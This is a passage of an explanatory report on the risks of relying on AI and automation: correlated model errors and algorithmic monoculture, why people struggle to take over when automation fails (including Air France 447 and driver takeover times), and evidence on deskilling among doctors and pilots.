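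A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. The majority was right on 84.3% of them and the best single model on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer 98.4% of the time, but the models that erred usually chose the same wrong option and outvoted those that were right.

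The formula for the effective number assumes that all forecasters are equally prone to error, that every pair is equally correlated, and that the user wants their average. It also leaves out any bias they share. If every forecaster is ten points too high, so is the average, however many there are.

Another limitation is that it uses only correlations between pairs. Three models might each be wrong half the time, with no correlation between any two. If they are fully independent, all three are wrong together one time in eight. But if either exactly one model or all three are wrong every time, with the four possible combinations equally likely, all three are wrong together one time in four, even though every pair is still uncorrelated.

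In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) proved that pairwise correlation cannot determine how often all the models in a group fail together. Chen then compared predicted and actual joint failures for 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on 5.2% of a set of competition maths problems, about two and a half times what their pairwise correlations predicted. That figure rests on 17 problems, and a problem that every model fails may have a wrong answer key. Still, the result suggests that the effective number can understate the risk of everything failing at once, which matters most for a fallback.

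AI models' errors in forecasting real events are also highly correlated, but these results need careful reading. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. All three are now old models. The correlation between each pair's errors was 0.74 to 0.82. Spiro concluded that the three work like "a single oracle with noise", and cited a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

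Spiro defined a model's error as its forecast minus the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. This makes errors correlate even between forecasters who have nothing in common, since both are too low when the event happens and too high when it does not. If half the questions resolve yes, and two forecasters who know nothing scatter their answers independently around 50% with a standard deviation of 20 points, their errors will correlate at 0.86. The three models' average correlation of 0.77 is therefore not evidence of a shared bias by itself, and the comparison with people is fair only if the models and people forecast similar questions.

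The study's better evidence is that all three models overestimated the chance of yes, by 7 to 14 points on average. Spiro also found no sign that human forecasters on Metaculus had picked up the models' biases after ChatGPT's launch, though the test was too weak to rule out a small effect.

### Hard questions and shared errors

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) object to the whole approach in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. They argue that saying models agree "too much" only makes sense relative to how much agreement we should expect. Garg and Raghavan had earlier helped write the papers that made monoculture a prominent worry.

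Models with no flaw in common can still make the same mistakes because some questions are harder than others. Suppose two models each have a 95% chance of answering any of 80 easy questions correctly and a 20% chance on each of 20 hard ones, and neither influences the other. Each gets about 80 right. If all the questions were equally hard, we would expect both models to be wrong on 4. Instead, both are wrong on about 13, nearly all of them hard, and their errors have a correlation of 0.56. By the effective-number formula, ten such models would count as only 1.7 independent models.

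When Jo and colleagues accounted for the difficulty of the HELM questions, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and some of the correlations became slightly negative. Unlike Kim and colleagues' baseline of random wrong answers, their method treats each answer option separately, so it can also account for wrong options that models are unusually likely to choose.

However, the method estimates how hard a question is from the answers of the same models. If all the models have the same flaw, it counts the questions they get wrong as hard and finds no monoculture. Jo and colleagues showed this with OpenAI's models, which seemed almost uncorrelated when analysed alone. The correlation reappeared as they added models from other companies. They also proved that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement. They concluded that the HELM data cannot show whether the models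 share flaws or the questions are simply hard.

Some of the evidence for shared flaws still holds. The models in the Hugging Face collection, which is more varied, fell into two clusters. These matched the models' origins, such as a common developer or model family, but not their overall accuracy or skill in particular subjects. Jo and colleagues accept this as real monoculture.

Kohli's study avoids part of the circularity because it measures difficulty by how much 100 human annotators disagreed about each item. Difficulty explained only 6.8% of the gap between the nine models' accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved, or 13.5% with a finer division of the items. Even on items where at least 80% of the people agreed, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges. But the items that people disagree about may not be the ones that models find hard, so this measure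 does not fully answer the objection.

Models may make the same mistake because they share a flaw or because the question is hard for all of them. The cause makes little difference to somebody who relies on a second model as a check, because either way the check fails on hard questions, where it is most needed. But the cause matters a great deal when choosing a remedy. A model with different training may catch an error caused by a shared flaw. If the question is hard for every model, the firm needs a better model, more information or a person who knows the subject.

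### When a better algorithm gives worse results

A shared algorithm can also do damage when it works as intended. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that firms can make worse decisions overall when they share an algorithm, even if it is more accurate than each firm's own judgement.

Here is an example in their setting, with invented numbers. Two firms each want to hire one of three applicants, two good and one weak. The firms hire in a random order, and each takes the applicant it ranks highest among those still available. Each firm's own recruiters rank the weak applicant first 20% of the time, second 50% and last 30%, independently of the other firm's recruiters. A hiring algorithm ranks the weak applicant second 60% of the time, last 40% and never first. The algorithm is more accurate than the recruiters, but if both firms used it, they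 would get the same list.

| Chance that a firm hires a good applicant | Other firm uses its recruiters | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its recruiters | 72% | 67.5% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 88% | 70% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. So both adopt it, and each ends up with a good hire 70% of the time instead of 72%. The rate falls because the firm that hires second has to take the second name on the list its competitor has already used, and 60% of the time that is the weak applicant. Its own recruiters would have assessed the remaining applicants afresh.

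The theorem requires that the firm hiring second do better with an independent ranking than with an equally accurate shared one, and that it do better when the first firm's ranking is less accurate. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that some standard models of ranking errors always meet these conditions, while in another, the Plackett-Luce model, sharing a ranking makes no difference. The loss also disappears if the algorithm is accurate enough. If the algorithm in the example put the weak applicant last half the time, firms sharing it would each make a good hire 75% of the time.

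The calculated losses were modest. In one case with three applicants, the hires were worth about 4% less than with human recruiters, and in another with three firms, the average value fell from 0.552 to 0.551. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) later put an upper bound on the loss in a related hiring market and concluded that monoculture does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare in that market. The earlier theorem is a fairly weak reason to avoid shared algorithms in practice. It matters mainly because it shows that firms can all make a sensible choice and end up worse off, with no malfunction to warn them.

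### Rejected by every firm

AI systems can perform well on average and still fail the same people everywhere. Cathy O'Neil wrote about Kyle Behm, who was repeatedly rejected for jobs. He eventually learned that all the firms were using the same hiring algorithm, which had apparently marked him down because of a mental health condition.

Kim and colleagues simulated the problem with real résumés and job descriptions. Each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. If 20 firms ranked applicants independently and at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm picked one of the 20 language models at random, about 20% got none. If all the firms used the same model, 75% would get none, since every firm would interview the same quarter. Some of the 20% were presumably unsuited to the job, so not all of these rejections were unfair.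 But using different models gave rejected applicants much less of a second chance than independent assessments would have.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, think this worry is overstated. The number of jobs does not depend on how firms choose between applicants. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten are left without one whether the firms use one algorithm or ninety. Using different algorithms would only change who those ten are. Even if the firms share an algorithm, someone the first firm turns down may be at the top of the next firm's list once the first has hired.

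In a second simulation, in which each firm could hire only one person, Kim and colleagues found that a single model had some advantages for applicants. Those who got jobs were more likely to get ones they wanted, because several firms made offers to the same people. A single model also reduced the disadvantage of people who could not apply everywhere. Sending 30 applications instead of one made an applicant about seven times as likely to find a job when firms ranked people at random, but only about twice as likely when they all used the same model. Employers did worse with a single model, as Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem would suggest, and did best when each used the latest model from one of the AI companies. Those models were more alike than a random selection, but also more accurate.

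Hedden and Raghavan's argument is convincing for hiring, where somebody has to fill each post. It is much weaker for decisions without a fixed number of places. A bank that wrongly rejects a borrower doesn't have to lend to someone else instead, and an insurer can write fewer policies. If all lenders use models that make the same mistake about self-employed people, for example, fewer people get loans in total. The argument also leaves out why people are jobless. Ten people will be jobless either way, but if the reason is that every firm's software penalises the same illness, society has a problem that it would not have if they had just been unlucky.

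### One repair for everyone

A common model also has advantages. It may be more accurate than anything its users could build separately, and a correction to it can reach all of them at once. Hedden and Raghavan argue that discrimination is easier to find and remove under a single algorithm, because the outcomes follow directly from one ranking. When many algorithms interact, each firm's system may look acceptable while the market as a whole excludes a group. Someone like Behm would then have to challenge dozens of firms instead of one supplier.

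They argue for this benefit in principle but do not show it in a real market. The repair also has to be right, because a faulty one can spread just as efficiently as a good one, as CrowdStrike's update did in 2024. And correcting a model does not help the people it has already rejected unless somebody reviews those decisions.

A shared algorithm can combine many separate assessments. Hedden and Raghavan simulated one that averaged the scores of many independent systems, and it chose better applicants than either an ordinary shared algorithm or separate algorithms at each firm. However, the systems in the simulation had independent errors, which is not true of today's language models. Somebody would also have to pay to build all the separate systems.

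The objection that Hedden and Raghavan find most compelling is about learning. If the first few recruiters on a hiring platform scroll past a good candidate, the platform may stop showing that candidate to anyone and never discover its mistake. They simulated people choosing repeatedly between two options of unknown quality, always taking whichever had done better so far. When everyone shared the same information, the group failed to identify the better option more often than when separate groups learned on their own, because after an unlucky start with that option, nobody tried it again.

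This weakens the case for having a single model to repair, because a supplier can only repair an error that somebody has noticed. People notice an outage within minutes, but often the only evidence of a wrong judgement about a borrower or an applicant is that another firm judged differently and turned out to be right. When every firm uses the same model, a known error can be corrected fastest, but an error is also least likely to be noticed.

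## Why do people perform badly when they suddenly have to take over?

A person who takes over from a failed machine has to notice the failure, find out what is happening, choose a response, carry it out and keep correcting until the situation is stable. Each step takes time, and a mistake in an early step usually spoils the later ones. For example, a driver who misjudges which lane is free will end up in the wrong lane even if she steers well.

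### From the alarm to a stable state

People are often slow to notice a failure unless the machine alerts them. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a review of research on people who supervise automated systems, describes an "automation conundrum", in which more reliable automation makes its supervisor less likely to notice a problem and step in effectively. A supervisor who has seen a long run of correct results has little reason to check the next one closely.

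Rebuilding situation awareness takes longer than getting into position. In conditionally automated driving, the car drives itself under certain conditions and the driver has to take over when alerted. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on such takeovers. Drivers take about the same time in different situations to get physically ready, for instance by putting their hands back on the wheel, but the time before they consciously steer or brake varies a great deal. Physical readiness may vary less because the movement is close to a reflex. A driver can therefore look ready before she knows what the cars around her are doing.

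People choose a response faster when they have practised a procedure that fits than when they have to invent one. When short of time, they also tend to overreact, braking or steering more sharply than they need to. They then have to correct the overreaction as well as the original problem, so stabilising the situation can take much longer than making the first response.

The steps do not always come in this order. Airlines and manufacturers expect pilots to steady the aircraft first and look for the fault afterwards, since a steady aircraft gives them time to think. This order works only if the person taking over can keep the system steady without knowing what is wrong.

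### A jolt at the switch

Switching to manual control can itself disturb a stable system. Suppose an automatic controller keeps the level in a tank constant by holding the inlet valve 70% open, while the manual control is still set to 50%, where somebody left it weeks ago. When the controller hands over, the valve moves to 50% at once. If the flow is proportional to the opening, the inflow drops by nearly 30% and the tank starts to drain, although the operator has not touched anything. The operator now has to deal with both the falling level and whatever caused the handover, and may well mistake one for a symptom of the other.

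Control engineers prevent the jump with bumpless transfer, which makes the manual setting follow the controller's output so that both are at 70% when the operator takes over. This keeps the valve still but doesn't show the operator why it was at 70%. If the controller had been compensating for a growing leak without the operator noticing, as Bainbridge feared, the manual setting will hold the valve at 70% while the leak keeps growing.

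### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and without consistent speed readings the autopilot disconnected. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French accident investigator BEA, reconstructs what followed from the flight recorders. The captain was resting, and two co-pilots were at the controls.

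| Time after disconnection | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The autopilot disconnects, followed by the automatic thrust control |
| about 2 s | The aircraft has rolled 8.4° without any input from the pilots |
| 11 s | The pilot who is not flying says that they have lost the speeds |
| 31 s | The speed display on the left side becomes correct again |
| 46 s | A continuous stall warning begins and lasts for 54 seconds |
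| 97 s | The captain returns; the aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet a minute |
| 263 s | The aircraft hits the sea |

The switch disturbed the aircraft much as it disturbs the tank. The aircraft rolled, and the loss of speed data also changed how the flight computers turned the pilots' stick movements into movements of the aircraft. It now responded to sideways movements of the stick in a way the pilots weren't used to, and it had lost its normal protection against stalling. The pilot flying moved the stick from side to side, almost as far as it would go, and raised the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds. BEA thought surprise explained this first reaction fairly well, but could not establish why he kept pulling the nose up.

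The two co-pilots had the right clue within 11 seconds. Their warning display listed consequences of the unreliable speed readings, such as the loss of automatic thrust, but had no message identifying the readings as unreliable. The co-pilots never connected these consequences with the procedure for unreliable speed. The pilot who was not flying read the messages out while the aircraft climbed at thousands of feet a minute. He then switched his colleague's display to another source of data when the original source was about to recover, which prolonged the false speed reading.

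An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover. Neither co-pilot mentioned the stall warning. Another alarm had already been sounding for 34 of the previous 46 seconds, and they may not have registered the new one. The pilot flying also seems to have feared at times that the aircraft was going too fast. He applied full thrust, as if for a stall, but raised the nose, as if to slow down.

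Later the stall warning became misleading. It stopped when the measured speeds became invalid, although the aircraft was still stalled. When the pilot flying correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. The captain had nearly 11,000 hours of flying experience, but he had not seen how the fall began and had no time to ask questions. BEA thought that by the time he could have worked it out, only an extremely purposeful crew that understood the situation well might have recovered.

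This was one accident, so we cannot use it to estimate how often handovers fail. BEA looked at other flights that had lost their speed readings in cruise and found that those crews did not apply the emergency manoeuvre either. Almost all the crews who heard a stall warning considered it surprising and irrelevant. Many crews described their doubts afterwards, so this kind of confusion does not always end in a crash.

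Training had not prepared the crew of Air France 447 for the handover. All three pilots had done a simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed in the previous months, but without the many messages they saw over the Atlantic. They had practised stalls at low altitude, in sessions where they knew the warning was coming. When people know which fault to expect, they practise responding to it but not noticing and understanding it, which is where this crew failed.

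### How many seconds drivers need

The co-pilots had 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning, but drivers usually have far less time. Researchers define takeover time as the interval between the car's request and the driver's first conscious input, typically a turn of the steering wheel by more than 2 degrees or a press of the brake pedal by more than 10%. According to Liang and colleagues, the mean across 520 cases in the literature was 2.72 seconds, with individual means between 0.69 and 19.79 seconds. In 1,143 cases from four vehicle manufacturers, the mean was only 1.14 seconds. These averages depend partly on the test setting, since experiments in real cars and in simulators can give quite different times.

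The average takeover time is also the wrong number to design for, because a minority of drivers take much longer than the rest. If takeover times follow a log-normal curve, as reaction times often do, with a mean of 2.72 seconds and a median of 2.4, about one driver in 60 would need more than 7 seconds just to begin steering or braking. Experimenters most often give distracted drivers 7 seconds to take over.

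At motorway speeds a few seconds are a long way. The table shows how far a car travels if it does not slow down.

| Time | 80 km/h | 100 km/h | 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.72 s (mean takeover time) | 60 m | 76 m | 98 m |
| 5 s (shortest suggested budget) | 111 m | 139 m | 181 m |
| 7 s (common budget) | 156 m | 194 m | 253 m |
| 15 s (longest suggested budget) | 333 m | 417 m | 542 m |

A car travelling at 130 km/h has to detect a problem more than half a kilometre ahead to give its driver 15 seconds to take over. It can do that where a mapped motorway ends, but hardly when a mattress has just fallen off a lorry.

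Liang and colleagues propose that designers treat the time budget as a sum:

time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer.

The buffer is the time left for the manoeuvre after the driver has reacted. Across the studies compared, the average takeover time was 2.65 seconds and the average buffer was 6.00, so the suggested time budgets averaged 8.65 seconds, more than the usual 7. One experiment tried buffers of 3, 4, 5 and 6 seconds, and 4 was the shortest that kept the collision rate within the limit its designers had set.

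Drivers who have more time to take over also take longer to respond, and they may dismiss a very early request as a false alarm. Liang and colleagues therefore offer a hypothesis for others to test, that more time improves results up to a point and then slowly makes them worse. Much of the decline they expect is in comfort and efficiency, while safety stays high, so the hypothesis is a poor reason to give people little time where a mistake would be dangerous.

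Laboratory studies may also make drivers look readier than they would be on the road. Most give the driver one fixed task to do while the car drives. *Task-specific versus free-choice non-driving-related tasks* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 people in a driving simulator and compared a fixed task with a free choice of activities that drivers could switch between. In the 20 seconds before the car asked for help, the median driver with a fixed task looked at the traffic once, while the median driver with a free choice did not look at all. On a scale of 0 to 100, drivers with a free choice trusted the car more (78 against 71) and felt less ready to take over (52 against 62). The link between absorption in these activities and collisions was also stronger when drivers chose freely, although reaction times showed no such difference. People at work usually choose what to do while a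 machine is busy, so the free-choice results probably apply better to them.

### Does more automation mean a harder fall?

Psychologists use the term "lumberjack effect" for the idea that the more a machine was doing for people, the worse they cope when it fails. The name comes from the saying that the higher the tree, the harder it falls. How much of a task the machine does is called the degree of automation. A machine with a low degree of automation might gather and analyse information, while one with a high degree also selects an action and may carry it out.

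In 2014 the psychologist Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments that had each compared at least two degrees of automation. They ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and by result, treating results as tied unless the difference was statistically significant. They then calculated Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the two rankings agree completely, −1 if one reverses the other, and 0 if they are unrelated. For example, if performance is significantly better with the highest of three degrees of automation than with the other two, which are tied, τ is 0.82.

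A higher degree of automation went with better performance while the machine worked (τ = .51, from 16 experiments). It also went with worse performance when people had to do the task by hand again (τ = −.34, from nine experiments) and with worse situation awareness (τ = −.29, from 11). τ measures how consistently the results point in one direction, not how large the differences are.

People seemed to perform worse after a failure mainly when the machine had been selecting actions rather than only analysing information. One explanation is that people understand a situation better if they have to decide what to do about it, even when somebody else has collected the facts. Among the six experiments that included both kinds of automation, the correlation with performance after a failure was −.90. That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because only two of the six seem to have measured how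 people managed without the machine, and members of the same research group ran both.

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study people in nuclear control rooms, doubted that the effect exists in complex professional work. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they pointed out that only four of the meta-analysis's 18 experiments used anyone other than students. The correlations in those four were mostly zero, which is a good reason to be cautious about applying the meta-analysis to control rooms. But only one of the four, with air traffic controllers, measured performance after people had gone back to manual work, so the evidence against the effect in professionals is a single null result.

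Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) then ran their own test, reported in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. Licensed crews carried out realistic procedures in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant, with different degrees of automation. Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. Workload and performance after a failure did not change. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model had little to offer designers of complex systems.

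Several of the people behind the meta-analysis, including Wickens and Onnasch, replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, arguing that the automation in the experiment had never failed. A computer system guided the crews through procedures, and it kept working throughout. The fault they had to handle was a valve in the plant that did not close. It would not be surprising if a better assistant helped people deal with a fault like that.

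Wickens and colleagues also criticised the measure of situation awareness because it asked operators which readings were important, and an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. The experiment had only eight crews in each condition, too few to rule out a moderate effect, and it did not measure routine performance. The operators themselves reported more trouble with being out of the loop at higher degrees of automation, which fits the model.

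Jamieson and Skraaning answered that null results are still informative, and that they suspected the effect was trivially small outside the laboratory. They also questioned what counts as a failure of automation. Automated systems often go wrong while working as designed, because something they rely on has failed. On Air France 447, for example, the autopilot disconnected as it should when it lost reliable speed data.

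For an AI outage, though, the first point in the reply seems decisive, because people lose their assistant when a model goes down, whereas the nuclear crews kept theirs. We can learn something useful from the crews' results about how an assistant affects people's handling of other faults, but very little about losing the assistant.

Later experiments partly support the lumberjack effect. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) had 204 students work as air traffic controllers in a simulation. For half of them, the software highlighted aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, and the student decided whether they would come too close. For the other half, the software found the conflicts and resolved them by sending one aircraft higher. In both groups, the software missed 6 of 30 conflicts, which the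 students had to handle themselves.

Students whose software resolved conflicts between aircraft took 12.1 seconds longer to deal with the ones it missed than students with less automation did. An airliner at 510 knots covers more than three kilometres in that time. But both groups caught about the same number of missed conflicts, so the extra automation did not clearly reduce accuracy.

Students were also less likely to catch the software's misses when they felt busier or more tired than usual. When a student rated her workload one point above her average on a ten-point scale, her odds of catching the next conflict the software missed fell by a factor of 1.75. An extra point of fatigue cut them by a factor of 1.4. The workload effect is a concern for simultaneous failures, in which people are likely to be busy already when the next task comes back. The role of trust is less clear. Students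 were better at catching the software's misses when they trusted it more than usual, but in an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, a rise in trust had made people slower.

Another experiment with a similar simulation found mixed results for highlighting. It had 192 participants and only one failure, which is closer to real work, where people often miss a first failure and get better at spotting later ones. The share of participants who missed the failure was 42 percentage points higher among those who had only the highlighting than among those whose software resolved conflicts. The highlighting-only group had apparently come to look only at the aircraft that the software highlighted. But when the automatic resolution failed and the highlighting still worked, participants who had both noticed 23.6 seconds sooner than those who had only the automatic resolution.

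The degree of automation is therefore a rather poor predictor by itself. Performance also depends on what information people still have after the failure and whether they have learned to look beyond what the machine shows them. In laboratory tasks, the evidence supports a moderate drop in performance, more clearly in speed than in accuracy. Among professionals, the effect is still neither proven nor refuted, because the experiment that would settle the matter is expensive and apparently has not been done. In that experiment, many experienced crews would suddenly lose a highly automated assistant that they had relied on for months.

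### How much carries over to office work

AI agents that do office work automate well beyond the point at which people in laboratory studies seemed to start performing worse when they had to take over. The agents find the information, analyse it, choose what to do and often do it. Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin (2026), in *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale*, argue that generative AI differs from earlier automation because it covers all these stages at once, for untrained people and on any subject. Researchers established the classic effects with trained operators on well-defined tasks, and Pak and colleagues say it is an open empirical question whether those effects persist, grow or change with generative AI.

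The word "trained" overstates the preparation of the students in many of those experiments, some of whom had only a few hours of practice. But even they knew the rules of the task and had done it by hand before the machine took over. An employee who asks an agent to reconcile accounts in software she has never used lacks both that knowledge and that experience.

The timings from cars and cockpits apply only to work that is just as urgent, such as fraud screening or ambulance dispatch. In most office work, the person taking over can read, ask a colleague and change her mind, which the crew of Air France 447 could not do.

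Situation awareness is likely to be a problem even without time pressure, and in one respect a worse problem than it is for drivers. A driver can see most of what she needs by looking at the road, but a person who takes over from an agent needs to know what it has already done, including the emails it has sent and the promises in them. Much of this may not appear on any screen she normally uses.

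Half-finished work can cause a problem similar to the valve's. Suppose an agent is working through 200 refunds, paying customers one by one and updating the company's list after every 20 payments. If the service fails after the 130th payment, the list shows only 120, and an employee who continues from there pays ten customers twice. She has followed the list correctly, but, like the valve's manual setting, it no longer matches the actual state. The safe first step is to stop all further payments and compare the list with the bank account.

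People may cope better if they choose when to take over. Asia Research News' *Lingnan University joint study* describes an experiment on systems that take over tasks and give them back. When the system controlled the timing, operators could become detached from the work, and their performance dipped temporarily after they got it back. Letting people decide when to hand over or reclaim a task helped them stay in control. A firm can give its staff that choice when it retires a model on a planned date, but not when an outage forces them to take over.

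The missing experiment on office work would be fairly cheap to run. Researchers could give experienced employees an agent for several weeks, withdraw it without warning in the middle of a task, and compare them with colleagues who had done the same work by hand. They would need to count duplicated and forgotten actions as well as measure the time to finish, because an employee who resumes quickly from an out-of-date list will seem to do well if only time is measured. The driving and air traffic studies suggest that most people would resume work soon enough, and that the worst errors would come from those who resumed before they understood what state the agent had left the work in.

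## Do people lose the skills they would need?

An experienced employee who loses her AI agent has done the work by hand before, while her newest colleague may never have. If both do badly without it, she may have lost the skill and he may never have learned it, or either of them may have stopped trying as hard.

People often use "deskilling" to describe three different things. The first is decay, when somebody stops using a skill she once had. Her unaided results get worse over months or years, and with practice she should recover faster than a beginner could learn. The second is never learning the skill, which some medical researchers call never-skilling. It shows up only in a comparison with people who trained without the machine. The third is reduced effort by somebody who still has the skill. Her results can drop within minutes of losing the machine, and may recover as quickly once she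 has a reason to try harder.

Each of these produces a low score, so a single test without AI is not enough to tell them apart. It helps to know how fast the score fell, what the person could do before, and whether they had any reason to try.

### Colonoscopies before and after AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021, comparing colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures before the software arrived and in 22.4% of 648 procedures afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage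 points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The study had no comparison group of doctors who never got the software, so anything else that changed that winter could explain the result. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the software arrived, so the doctors may have been rushed or tired. An obvious check would have been how long they spent withdrawing the camera, when they do most of their looking, but Zhou (2025) noted in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a summary for specialists, that the study did not report this.

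The patients also differed between the two periods, but the fall in the share of women, from 62% to 55%, should have raised the detection rate, because men are more likely to have adenomas. After adjusting for such differences, Budzyń and colleagues put the fall in the odds of finding an adenoma at 31%, slightly more than the 27% in the raw figures. They told The Hospitalist, a medical news outlet, that the fall was larger in centres that had started with higher detection rates. This is weak evidence of deskilling, because a centre that starts high partly by luck will tend to fall back anyway. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in diagnosis, treats before-and-after results like this one as a source of hypotheses, which seems right.

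Even if the software caused the fall, lack of practice is unlikely to be the reason. The doctors had 28 years of experience on average, the fall appeared within three months, and they were still doing nearly half of the colonoscopies without AI. A change in how they looked at the screen would explain it better. Zhou cites an eye-tracking study in which people's eyes moved less across the image when the software was on. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (2026) suggests that habits formed while using AI may persist when it is unavailable. The Polish doctors may have searched less thoroughly for adenomas while still being able to recognise them.

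A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI software, while they used it, and after its removal. The researchers measured the share of procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

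| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's unaided results had changed significantly after adjustment for differences between patients. Six of the 13 doctors did worse after using the software than before, five did better and two stayed about the same. Three of the less experienced doctors did only 14 to 25 procedures in the last phase, so their individual results mean very little.

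The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The confidence interval for the experienced Norwegian doctors runs from a 24% fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12% rise, and the Polish interval runs from a 47% fall to an 11% fall. A fall of 15% or 20% is compatible with both. A simple test of the difference between the two estimates gives a p-value of about 0.07, so the difference could be due to chance.

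Pedersen and colleagues think timing may explain the difference. The Polish doctors still used AI on some days and worked without it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors no longer had it. A habit of relying on the software might fade once it is gone. The Norwegian procedures without AI also took place, on average, four to six months after those with it, so a drop in performance in the first few weeks could have been lost in the average. People in an outage are in the same position as the Polish doctors, because they were using AI the day before.

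The choice of measure may matter too. The Norwegian figures would not have shown a loss confined to adenomas smaller than 5 mm. In Poland, the number of advanced adenomas found per procedure hardly changed, but these are so rare that the study could easily have missed a difference. The experienced Norwegians found no more polyps with the software than without it. They may have paid it little attention, in which case they would not have come to rely on it much.

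A Japanese study followed doctors for longer, covering more than 4,700 colonoscopies over three years, according to an editorial about it, *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025). Detection without AI did not decline, and doctors who had started with high detection rates improved. However, the study took place at a single centre, and the research team included developers of the software. Doctors also tend to improve over three years anyway, which could hide a loss of skill. Together, the colonoscopy studies give some evidence that skills dip temporarily while doctors have AI, but very little evidence of lasting decline.

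### What pilots forget

Colonoscopy combines handling, looking and judging. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested hand skills and thinking separately in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. Sixteen airline pilots, averaging nearly 18,000 flying hours each, flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different levels of automation.

The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact. Only two of the 16 said they at least sometimes practised with both the autopilot and the flight director, a display that shows the pilot which control movements to make, turned off. Yet when they flew the arrival with both off, they strayed more than 10 knots from the assigned speed in 15% of cases, compared with 8% on autopilot, and that difference could be due to chance. Bainbridge expected physical skill to fade without use, and these pilots were a little rusty but far from novices.

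Thinking was the bigger problem. The pilots had to navigate by radio beacons, without the computer that normally follows the route for them. All had learned this in training, but none still practised it. Fifteen could tune the equipment correctly, but only one completed the exercise without an error. Four never set the final approach course printed on their chart, and three descended below the minimum altitude. They still knew how to work the equipment, but lost track of where they were and what they had to do next.

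Casner and colleagues also made instruments fail and switched off the automatic warnings. Nearly all the pilots noticed that something was wrong, but only nine diagnosed a faulty heading indicator. When every airspeed reading was false, as at the start of the Air France 447 accident, 15 of the 16 flew on until the stall warning went off, and half of them set it off at least four times. Pilots who said they practised puzzling faults in training did no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suggest that these pilots may have practised only a few familiar faults.

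This doesn't prove that automation eroded the skills, because nobody had tested the same pilots years earlier. An older experiment, reported by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer in 1971, did test the same pilots twice, first when they had been trained to proficiency and again after four months without flying. Their hand-eye skills held up well, but they had become significantly worse at recalling procedures and keeping track of the flight. Those pilots had stopped flying altogether, though, while airline pilots can in principle stay in practice by following what the computer does.

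Some people apparently keep the skills they would need. Pilots reported thinking about something unrelated to the flight 20% of the time with the navigation computer running, compared with 5% without it. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (r = .56). With only 16 pilots, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. Weaker pilots may also just be more easily distracted.

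If thinking skills do fade faster than hand skills, that is a problem for offices. Accountants and claims handlers use hardly any hand skill. Their work consists of remembering procedures, keeping track of what they have done and noticing when a number looks wrong, and an AI agent takes over all of these tasks.

### Giving up sooner

Using a chatbot for ten minutes seems to be enough to make people worse at fractions, even though that is too short a time for anyone to forget how they work. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. In each, one group worked through a series of problems with GPT-5 available in a sidebar, and the other worked alone. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone the same three problems to solve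 unaided. Participants could skip any problem. The table shows the results for those three problems, after exclusions.

| Experiment | Solved, after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
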